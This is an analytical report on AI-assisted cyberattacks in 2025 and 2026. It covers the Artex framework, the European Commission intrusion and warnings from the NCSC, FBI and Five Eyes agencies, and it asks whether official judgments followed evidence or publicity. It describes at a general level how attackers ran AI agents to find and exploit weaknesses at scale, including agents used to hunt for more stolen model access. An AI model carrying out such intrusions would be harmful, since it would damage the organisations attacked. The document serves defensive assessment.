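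The FBI said some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. This shows how quickly an attack can go, but not how long one usually takes or how long the same attackers would have needed without Artex. The FBI also said Artex let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. That would be a large uplift for novices, but the alert's main cases do not establish it because they involve state-backed hackers, who are not novices.

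Amazon made a more limited claim the same day about how much AI helps attackers. According to Greig, Amazon found that Artex let smaller groups run several intrusion campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before. In one campaign, thieves used stolen access to AI models to run agents that searched for more access to steal.

The FBI published its alert during a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and other organisations. Stanton (2026) noted in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to Artex. Some had ordinary technical causes.

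### The attack on the European Commission

On 19 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that attackers had used AI against it. It had detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it internally four days later (Xinhua, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October*, 2026). The attack reportedly disrupted staff systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took applications offline as a precaution.

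The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but would not name it. An unnamed EU official told Politico that the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, had identified the tool as Artex. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) repeats that report. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole, though the Commission had notified some individuals. Regnier knew of no ransom demand and would not say who was responsible.

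Regnier also called the attack an "AI-generated cybercampaign", and Cameron (2026) used "AI-generated" in the headline *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*. Xinhua used "AI-assisted" in its headline. Those terms suggest very different roles for AI, and the Commission had not published enough to show which was accurate. The case is good evidence that attackers used AI against a major institution and caused disruption, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did or whether the attackers could have done the same without it.

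### The warnings of November and December 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers used automation to try to find and exploit weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems. Some incidents caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). The agency named Artex, Cairn and four other frameworks, and said such tools "come and go".

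It is difficult to say how large the rise is or when it began. Neither Faisal nor Martin gives a number of incidents. In late September, Martin reported that attacks had not yet risen to match the record number of software fixes, and on 3 November experts still had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its "marked rise" to September.

These statements can both be true. Victims may have reported the autumn's incidents late, or recognised them as AI-assisted only after learning what the frameworks' activity looked like. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total number of attacks stays the same, if attackers who used to work by hand switch to agents.

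CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, gave a similar warning. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had hit. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German authorities also issued alerts about familiar attacks that now moved faster and reached further.

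On 5 December the FBI widened its November warning about Artex to cover all tools of that kind. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and reports campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). It does not mean that the attackers had systems more intelligent than people. The FBI found that attackers using Artex mostly chose DeepSeek's relatively cheap Flash models.

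The FBI drew on its own investigations and on reports from victims. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, it published indicators, including 102 internet addresses, so that other organisations could look for the same activity. It warned that some of the addresses might since have passed to innocent users. The notice does not give the number of incidents or name any victims. ThreatRoundup adds that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, so "largely automated" describes intrusions that AI agents carried out under human direction.

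### How "nothing new" can still be an uplift

The NCSC said that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new and that the frameworks gave them no new capability. It did describe an "uplift in capability", but this was a gain in throughput. CISA likewise wrote that the frameworks increased attackers' speed and scale without changing their techniques or the flaws they targeted.

Attackers could take the same kinds of action as before but achieve more with the same time and money. The NCSC said that agents can move from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, try every possibility they find, learn immediately from failures, and work cheaply on many targets.

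The following invented figures show how each change could help an attacker who uses exactly the same techniques as before:

| Change | Person | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Checks 100 of a company's 2,000 possible weak points | Checks all 2,000 | The chance of finding the only real one rises from 5% to 100% |
| Speed | Needs two days to break in | Needs three hours | The agent gets in before the owner fixes the flaw a day later |
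| Cost | £500 an attempt | £10 an attempt | An attempt that brings in £100 on average becomes profitable |

The cost of carrying out an attack may matter most to small organisations. A criminal who loses £400 on the average attempt will leave them alone, however easy they are to break into. If an attempt costs £10, they become worth attacking.

Agents are noisy, which reduces the attacker's gain from using them. They generate heavy traffic and interact with almost anything they find, so defenders can detect them more easily than a careful human. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, describes this as trading stealth for speed. Suppose defenders in the first example stop 90% of the agent's attacks and none of the person's. The agent's success rate falls from 100% to 10%, which is still twice the person's. If they stop 98%, it falls to 2%, below the person's. Noise matters much less where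 nobody is watching or defenders respond too slowly. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be quieter.

How much AI helps therefore depends on the victim as well as the attacker. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. If the company in the first example fixes its only real weak point, an agent that checks all 2,000 finds nothing, like a person who checks 100.

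## What counts of attacks and exploited flaws show

Britain's count of serious cyber incidents did not keep rising as official judgments of AI's help to attackers grew more alarming. The number of incidents that the NCSC classed as nationally significant more than doubled in the year to August 2025, then fell by 61% in the year to August 2026. During that second year, Anthropic reported a spying campaign run largely by AI and later restricted a model because of its hacking ability. If AI had made attackers much more effective by 2026, serious attacks should have become more common.

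### Britain's incident totals

The NCSC's incident team sorts attacks by severity and potential impact on the UK, according to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023). The top three categories count as "nationally significant", and the second of these, "highly significant", ranks just below a national emergency.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC helped with | Nationally significant | Highly significant |
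|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 371 | – | 4 |
| 2024 | – | 430 | 89 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | – |

The totals of 371 and 430 come from the NCSC's press release *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* (2024), which describes them as incidents "handled". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* gives the 2025 figures and the more serious incidents of 2024, and Constantin gives the 2026 figures from the annual review. The count of four highly significant incidents in 2023 has the weakest source, Advania's *ncsc annual review 2025*, which is a post on the IT company's forum. A dash means that these sources don't give the figure.

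From 2025 to 2026, reports rose by 6%, but the number of incidents that needed the agency's help fell by 21%. The agency classed 21% of the incidents it helped with as nationally significant in 2024, 48% in 2025 and 24% in 2026. The rise in 2025 is as puzzling as the fall in 2026. The agency helped with almost exactly the same number of incidents in 2024 and 2025, so either attacks became far more serious or it put more of them in its top categories.

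Highly significant incidents rose from four to 12 in the year to August 2024, and to 18 the year after. The full increase is too large to be chance, although the second year's rise alone could be. At the time of the first rise, the NCSC expected AI to give skilled attackers little help with exploits or with moving through networks, and Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely. AI is therefore unlikely to explain most of the first year's rise.

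New Zealand's NCSC dealt with three highly significant incidents in the first quarter of 2026, its first since the 2021/22 financial year, according to its *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, and they came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and before the autumn's attacks with frameworks such as Artex.

### Four a week or 80 a year

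In spring 2026 Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (The Record, 2026) reports that the rate had held fairly steady since he first gave the figure in October 2025. But Constantin reports 80 incidents for the whole year, or about 1.5 a week. At four a week from 1 September, the agency would have reached 80 by mid-January.

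A change in the categories could explain the difference, but neither The Record nor Constantin mentions one. The agency might also have downgraded incidents after investigating them, since an attack can look much worse on the first day than it turns out to be. Or Horne may have used an older average, since 204 incidents in the year to August 2025 is also about four a week.

He may have meant a different group of incidents. In a lecture in June, according to RUSI, he said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, which is also about four a week. Computer Weekly's headline gave the period as five months, but RUSI's version is more likely to be right because RUSI hosted the lecture.

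Because this discrepancy is unexplained, the fall to 80 is weak evidence that Britain became safer. The number of incidents that needed the agency's help also fell. This may be a more reliable measure, though it depends partly on when the agency decides to step in.

### What the totals leave out

The NCSC's reporting year ends on 31 August, so the 2026 total excludes the autumn, when the agency saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Mythos Preview was announced less than five months before the reporting year ended. The totals therefore provide little evidence about the models and attack frameworks that prompted the most alarming judgments.

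The incidents are also not a representative sample of attacks. In the year to August 2024, only 20 of the 430 incidents involved ransomware, though the NCSC considered ransomware the most pervasive cyber threat to UK organisations.

The agency's warnings can raise or lower the totals. That year it sent 542 tailored notifications to organisations, up from 258 the year before. Almost half concerned activity that comes before a ransomware attack, and organisations that acted in time might never have had a serious incident to report. Other warnings may have revealed intrusions that the victims would otherwise have missed. By 2026 the agency's Early Warning service was alerting 8,500 organisations a year to suspected compromises.

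A count also gives a minor incident the same weight as a disaster in the same category. Constantin reports that Jaguar Land Rover put its direct costs from a 2025 attack at about £196 million, and that the NCSC said the attack contributed to UK growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. Government research puts the yearly cost of malicious cyber activity to all UK organisations at £14.7 billion, so one company's direct costs equalled more than 1% of the national figure. An attack can also be alarming but do little damage. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had worked.

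### More flaws found, but no matching rise in exploitation

On 3 November 2026 officials cited the surging number of flaws that software makers were finding as evidence that AI was transforming security. Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. But Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

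Discoveries of flaws can surge without a similar surge in attacks because defenders can fix many flaws before any attacker learns of them. Attackers also have plenty of older flaws to use. The NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which victims had not installed the available fixes.

Exploitation could still rise later. Attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, and Google found that the exploit_agent system turned such fixes into attacks automatically. If 2% of fixed flaws are useful to attackers, an increase from 100 to 1,000 fixes a month would raise the number of new ways into systems that nobody has updated from two to 20 a month. By producing more fixes, defenders' use of AI could temporarily increase the danger to organisations that update slowly, even if attackers never find a zero-day themselves.

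Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible because attackers who used Cairn often got in through weak passwords, and attacks of that kind can increase without any increase in exploited software flaws. Exploitation can also increase without a "corresponding" rise, for example if it grows by a tenth while the number of flaws found triples.

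### Zero-days used in attacks and the time to exploitation

A count of the zero-days that attackers have exploited is an imperfect measure of their abilities, though it may seem better than a count of all flaws found. It includes only those used in attacks that somebody has caught, so it rises when investigators get better at spotting attacks and falls when attackers get better at hiding them. It also counts a flaw once, whether a spy used it against one journalist or a criminal used it against thousands of companies.

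AI can raise this count by helping attackers find more zero-days, or lower it by helping defenders find and fix the same flaws first. A flat count could mean that AI had little effect on either side, or that large effects on both cancelled out.

Another common measure is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation. The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that this time had shrunk to days. Averages of this time can make recent attackers look faster than they are, because the averages leave out recently disclosed flaws that will be exploited later.

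Suppose attackers eventually exploit ten of the flaws disclosed each year, five of them after ten days and five after 400 days. The true average is 205 days. An analyst who studies the latest year's flaws a month after it ends will see only the quick cases and calculate an average of ten days. Compared with an older year, attackers will seem to have become about 20 times faster, although their speed has not changed.

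Zero-days distort the average further. Attackers exploit them before disclosure, so an analyst who includes them must record a negative delay for each. More zero-day attacks would then lower the average even if attackers were exploiting published flaws no faster than before.

Analysts can avoid both problems by measuring the share of newly disclosed flaws that attackers first exploit within a fixed period after disclosure, such as a week. The surge in disclosures also affects that share, so analysts need the number of quickly exploited flaws as well. If attackers exploit 20 of 1,000 new flaws within a week one year and 30 of 3,000 the next, the share halves from 2% to 1% while the number rises by half.

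### When attempts rise tenfold

Counts of attempts can be just as misleading. Suppose attackers who work by hand make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them. They then switch to AI agents, which are cheaper but fail more often, and make 10,000 attempts a year with a success rate of 0.3%. Attempts rise tenfold, but successful attacks rise only from 20 to 30 a year.

| Measure (invented figures) | By hand | With agents | Change |
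|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.3% | Down 85% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 30 | Up 50% |
| Attempts that defenders notice (10%, then 50%) | 100 | 5,000 | 50 times as many |
| Total damage (£100,000 per success, then £50,000) | £2 million | £1.5 million | Down 25% |

In this example, a firewall company could truthfully report detecting 50 times as many attacks, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that the average attack had become much less likely to work. Victims would suffer 50% more successful attacks but lose less money overall, because the agents break into smaller organisations.

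The 50-fold rise combines a tenfold increase in attempts with a fivefold increase in the share that defenders notice. Agents generate heavy traffic, so this second effect could distort any statistic based on detected attempts. If agents generated less traffic and defenders noticed only 5% of their attempts, the same 10,000 attempts would produce 500 detections instead of 5,000. The reported number would fall by 90% even though the number of attacks had not changed.

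In this example, attackers who make ten times as many attempts will have more successes in total as long as their success rate stays above 0.2%, a tenth of what it was.

### Separating AI from everything else

Even a perfect count of successful attacks would not show how many AI had caused. In simplified form:

change in attacks = effect of AI + effect of everything else

Successful attacks rose from 20 to 30 in the example, but that rise alone is not enough to tell how many attacks AI added. If more people had turned to crime and would have brought the total to 25 without AI, then AI added five attacks. If better security would have reduced the total to 15 without AI, then AI added 15.

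International conflict was a plausible cause of attacks in Britain in 2026. According to The Record, Horne said that most of the nationally significant incidents his teams were handling came directly or indirectly from states. In March, after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, the NCSC had warned that British organisations faced a higher risk of indirect cyber threats. Governments' reasons for attacking can change quickly, whether or not their hackers have better tools.

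AI also helps defenders, so attackers could gain from it even while total harm falls. In December 2024 the NCSC went further than it had that January and expected AI's benefit to cyber defence to exceed any help it gave attackers. If that forecast was right, falling incident totals would not be evidence that attackers had gained little from AI.

Counting only AI-assisted attacks avoids some of these problems but creates others, because investigators rarely know what tools an attacker used. Suppose AI plays a part in 30 of 100 incidents in each of two years. In the first year, investigators recognise its role in three. In the second, they know what traffic from Artex and Cairn looks like, and they recognise its role in 15. Reported AI-assisted attacks rise fivefold, although the true number is 30 in both years.

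Delays, by contrast, lower the newest figures. Victims may discover an intrusion months after it happened, and investigators may need longer still to work out whether an agent carried it out. A count of AI-assisted attacks for autumn 2026 would therefore probably be too low at first, so a later upward revision would not by itself mean that attacks had accelerated.

Measuring the trend more reliably would require methods that stay the same from year to year. Researchers could leave identical decoy systems on the internet and record who tries to break in. Investigators could also check a random sample of incidents for AI use and apply the same criteria to older cases.

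## Whether the revisions followed evidence or publicity

Counts of attacks can't confirm the more alarming judgments of 2026, so it matters whether officials and companies reached them in response to new evidence or to the headlines about it.

### A test for revisions

A revision follows the evidence if it meets four conditions:

1. A new observation came before the revision.
2. The observation bore on the claim that changed. A flaw found by AI, for example, says little about phishing.
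3. Other people could check the observation.
4. The judgment depended on the observation. A different result would not have led to the same revision.

The need for the last condition follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if AI helps attackers a lot ÷ chance of it if AI helps them little)

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that AI helps attackers a lot or only a little. A model then passes a test that it would pass 80% of the time if AI helped a lot and 20% of the time if it helped only a little. The analyst should now be 80% sure that AI helps a lot. News stories about AI attacks are much weaker evidence because they would probably appear either way. If the chance of seeing them is 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, they raise the probability only from 50% to 51%.

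Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argued in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that press coverage is biased because any attack that involves AI makes headlines, while one more phishing victim isn't news.

### Five revisions compared

| Revision | New observation first? | Relevant to the claim? | Could others check it? | Did the judgment depend on it? |
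|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's change of wording, January to November 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| NCSC's change, May 2025 to November 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| OpenAI's first High rating, February 2026 | Partly | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Reaction to Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Yes | Yes for exploits, less so for finding flaws | Hardly at first, better by June | Varied |
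| Five Eyes statement, June 2026 | None cited | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Google has the strongest case for having followed evidence rather than publicity. It changed its wording a few months after finding malware that queried a language model in live attacks. Its account records still looked much as they had in January, so it would have had little reason to change without the malware. In February 2026 it reported no breakthrough by state-linked groups, although Anthropic's account of an AI-run spying campaign had drawn wide attention three months earlier. However, the malware's relevance is limited because a new kind of malware doesn't show that attackers achieved more.

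One program on Google's list, known as PromptLock, had already caused a false alarm. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains that security analysts mistook a university research prototype for real malware. It did not work outside a laboratory. Hutchins recalled that news sites and security companies had discussed it for weeks. Google's verdict did not depend on PromptLock, which it listed as experimental.

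The NCSC had plenty of new evidence between May 2025 and November 2026, including investigated intrusions and much better test results. Outsiders can't tell which evidence influenced its judgment, because the agency also used classified intelligence. It is also unclear what would have changed its mind. In November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the months ahead, even though exploitation had not risen to match the surge in flaws.

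The NCSC's post of 1 December more clearly followed evidence. It came after a published test on a simulated network, which two OpenAI models solved and an earlier one failed. If all three had failed, the agency would have had no basis for announcing a "step change".

OpenAI gave its first High rating as a precaution, so only a clearly weak result, not an ambiguous one, could have prevented it. This is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards, but it means the rating depends only loosely on the evidence.

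Reactions to Mythos Preview varied too much to say that they all followed evidence or all followed publicity. People who raised the alarm on the day of the announcement mostly had to trust Anthropic. By June, Epoch AI could check the claims against benchmark scores and users' reports, which supported a leap in exploit development more clearly than one in finding flaws. For example, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But that included other models, such as OpenAI's, so it doesn't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

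### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes countries, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, share intelligence. On 22 June 2026 the heads of six of their cyber agencies signed a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand and Horne for the UK. David Imbordino, who ran cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, signed for the United States.

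They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

It is unclear what the signatories expected to happen within months. They may have meant that the models would improve, that attackers would start using them, or that anyone would be able to download equally good ones. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that models capable of "wreaking havoc" would soon be publicly available, but the signatories didn't write that. They also gave no probability or level of confidence, although the NCSC does in its own assessments.

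In his RUSI lecture earlier that month, Horne had given a later date, 2028, for large-scale AI attacks on old technology. Both forecasts can be right, because models may gain an ability long before criminals use it widely. But an executive who read only the joint statement would probably plan for a much earlier deadline.

The agencies wrote that adversaries were "already using AI to move faster and more effectively", a claim about both use and uplift, but they cited no attack, test or figure as evidence. CyberScoop noted that they didn't refer to secret sources either. NCSC New Zealand, one signatory's agency, explained its reasoning a little further in a separate document, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. It argues that models which find flaws efficiently for developers will do the same for attackers, who can then exploit those flaws faster and on a larger scale.

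The agencies recommended five actions:

- Connect fewer systems to the internet.
- Install security updates faster.
- Deal with systems that their makers no longer support.
- Restrict who can reach critical systems.
- Rehearse the response to an intrusion.

They conceded that these actions were "not new" but called them urgent. They also urged organisations to use AI for defence. Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), traced the familiar advice to a US Senate hearing in 1998. He thought the statement "more measured than some of the breathless headlines about it".

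Several events had put AI and hacking in the news just before. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on 9 June. According to CyberScoop, a threat report from Amazon then persuaded the Trump administration to put export controls on Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic called the decision a "misunderstanding" and shut off access to both models. CyberScoop added that older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what Amazon had described.

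The statement mentions none of this. Its timing is consistent with a response to better models, the political dispute or private intelligence, but the agencies may have started drafting it before any of these events.

The vagueness of the agencies' statement also made it easy to use for other purposes. It did not mention China, but Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the homeland security committee of the US House of Representatives, said it underscored what his committee had heard about China, which was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American AI.

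Later events support the warning about speed. By December, OpenAI had rated a model Critical, AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly, and models had solved a test that AISI had expected to remain unsolved for much longer. But a forecast can prove correct even if it was based on weak evidence, so these events don't show what evidence the agencies had in June.

### Warning before the harm

One good argument for warning without publishing proof is that agencies may have evidence they can't release without exposing how they got it. The NCSC, for example, draws partly on classified intelligence.

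The other is that proof may come too late. If a hospital needs a year to replace an old system and attackers need six months to learn to exploit it, waiting for the first attacks guarantees that the hospital will be late. The probability of harm doesn't need to be high either. In simplified form, acting early is worthwhile if:

reduction in the chance of an attack × loss from the attack > cost of acting

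Suppose replacing the system early costs £50,000 and an attack on it would cost £1 million. Replacing it early saves money on average if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than five percentage points. An agency can therefore be right to warn of something that probably won't happen.

Schneier took the warning seriously because, he argued, hacking used to require skill, but software has steadily reduced the skill needed, and AI is reducing it faster. People who can do harm without years of training also miss the professional norms that training tends to instil. This argument did not depend on any one company's claims, and Schneier was not simply repeating Anthropic's publicity, since he had been highly critical of its secrecy about Mythos Preview.

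The same arguments make warnings less informative. If an agency would warn at a probability of 5%, an executive can't tell from the warning alone whether the danger is remote or almost certain. The warning is also hard to prove wrong, because if attacks don't rise, the agency can credit the organisations that listened. Secrecy only partly excuses this vagueness, because an agency can publish a probability and a confidence level while protecting its sources.

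Agencies also have their own interests. According to Martin, the NCSC set out its November warnings in an annual review that also announced a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. This is a reason to want evidence that others can check, though it doesn't make the warnings insincere.

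Vague alarm can also lead organisations to buy the wrong things. Hutchins objected to security companies' claims that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He pointed out that the computer worm SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds in 2003. He also cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how long criminals take to get from the first computer they enter to another one, or to higher privileges. The average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and reached 29 minutes in 2025. AI may have contributed to the later part of the fall.

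Parts of his sceptical argument soon went out of date, as some reassuring official judgments had. In September 2026 he called AI-automated attacks "extremely rare", but in November the NCSC reported a marked rise that had begun in September. He also estimated from AISI's early tests that each successful takeover of a simulated network by Mythos Preview cost about $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. In November a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 on a harder network.

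Hutchins and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies mostly agreed on what organisations should do. He recommended securing the network properly before buying more alarms, which is close to the agencies' advice. They disagreed about whether defenders also need AI.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The clearest case of publicity without evidence came from a university. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and the other two at the company Safe Security.

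They had not examined 2,811 attacks for signs of AI. They labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups in 2023 and 2024:

| Group | Attacks counted |
|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 |
| RansomHub | 548 |
| Akira | 314 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 |
| BlackBasta | 155 |
| Cactus | 93 |
| DragonForce | 84 |
| Funksec | 74 |
| Total | 2,272 (80.83% of 2,811) |

The figure is the share of attacks carried out by groups the researchers believed had used AI, which could be far higher than the share in which AI played any part. For example, if a group once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks would be counted as AI-driven.

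The labels were also poorly supported. The paper cites general CISA pages about four of the groups. For Akira, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period studied. Only Funksec's cited source has a title that describes the group as already powered by AI, and Funksec accounts for 2.6% of the attacks.

The claim spread for months. The research group's own *Newsletter #59* (2025) said its researchers had been "able to determine" the 80% figure. In September, Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) said the statistic was not theoretical but came from "comprehensive, real-world data". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* also repeated it.

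Later that year, security researchers publicly criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that the description was untrue of the many groups he monitored. He also objected that it described Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Hutchins said he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the method. The paper gives WannaCry, the worm he had stopped in 2017, as an example of an AI-powered attack.

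MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine reported that it also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but they leave out the number in the paper's subtitle.

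The paper fails on relevance because its counts of attacks by each group, though real, had no bearing on how often the attackers used AI. It does better on openness, because anyone could see from its published table how the total was reached. Critics could not check Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign in this way, because the company did not define the unit of work or release the records.

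### Publicity and the dates of revisions

Counts of news stories or internet searches could help to show whether attention drove official judgments. An agency's warning produces coverage of its own, so a peak after the warning is not evidence of what prompted it. Researchers would need to count coverage in the weeks before the warning, leaving out stories about the agency itself. They would also have to include bursts of publicity after which officials changed nothing, because looking only at revisions would produce a connection whether or not one existed.

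The dates of some well-known stories allow a rougher comparison:

| Publicity | What followed |
|---|---|
| WormGPT, July 2023 | In January 2024 the NCSC still expected only limited help with exploits |
| "80% of ransomware", September 2025 | The NCSC's review that autumn still found attackers improving existing methods |
| Anthropic's spying case, November 2025 | In February 2026 Google reported no breakthrough by state-linked groups |
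| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | In June the Five Eyes agencies warned of change within "months" |

In the first three cases, the publicity did not lead the listed bodies to a more alarming judgment. The NCSC made its largest change, shifting its concern from phishing to software flaws, in May 2025, before the last three stories. Mythos Preview best fits the idea that publicity drove the revisions, but it also came with the strongest new evidence. Four selected cases can't establish a pattern, but they are evidence against the idea that officials simply followed the news.

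### When officials were late

Officials can also react too slowly to evidence. In April 2024 researchers showed that GPT-4, working as an agent, could exploit most of the publicly known flaws it was tested on. The NCSC had judged three months earlier that AI's help with exploits would be limited, and it did not issue a new assessment until May 2025. Some caution was justified, because the test was small and did not involve defended networks. Still, 13 months is a long wait for an organisation deciding how quickly to install updates.

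Part of the delay comes from the publishing schedule. The NCSC's second and third assessments were 18 months apart. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows about 14-fold in that time. Even at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, it grows almost fivefold. An assessment that is accurate when published can therefore be badly out of date before the next one appears. The NCSC partly fills the gap with speeches and blog posts, but these rarely state probabilities as precisely.

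Warnings about actual attacks came weeks or months late. The FBI traced malicious use of the Artex framework to at least August 2026 but issued its alert in mid-November. In late November, the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. Investigators need time to confirm what happened, and a premature alert can misdirect defenders. But during the delay, attackers could use Artex against organisations that had not heard of it.

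The Five Eyes statement may have been late. CyberScoop wrote that it mirrored what many experts had been saying for the past year, and that attackers could already get models able to exploit weaknesses. On that reading, the evidence had supported the statement for some time, and publicity in June 2026 may have prompted the agencies to make it when they did. A revision can therefore follow both evidence and publicity.

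### When one company supplies both

The timing of a revision can't show whether it followed evidence or publicity when both came from the same announcement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published its test results, examples of flaws and reasons for restricting the model the same day. An official who changed a judgment the next week could have been persuaded by the results or alarmed by the headlines.

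The company also decides which results to publish, and publicity can create more evidence. For example, the surge in flaws that officials cited in November depended partly on how many people had started looking for them because of Anthropic's announcement.

The best check on publicity is evidence from people with no stake in Anthropic's success. Curl's developers, for instance, judged for themselves which reports were real, and their assessment was much less favorable than Anthropic's. AISI runs its own tests but depends on Anthropic for access to models before release or without safeguards. Partners such as Palo Alto Networks are less independent because they received early access and sell security products.

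Actions that cost a company money, such as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, are some evidence that it believes its own warning, though not that the warning is correct.

Agencies could make their revisions easier to judge by publishing, before a test, what they would conclude from each possible result. For example, before AISI tests models from outside and inside its next simulated network, the NCSC could say what it would conclude if the models succeeded from both positions, only from the inside, or from neither. If it then kept to those conclusions, readers wouldn't have to guess whether the result or the headlines had changed its judgment.
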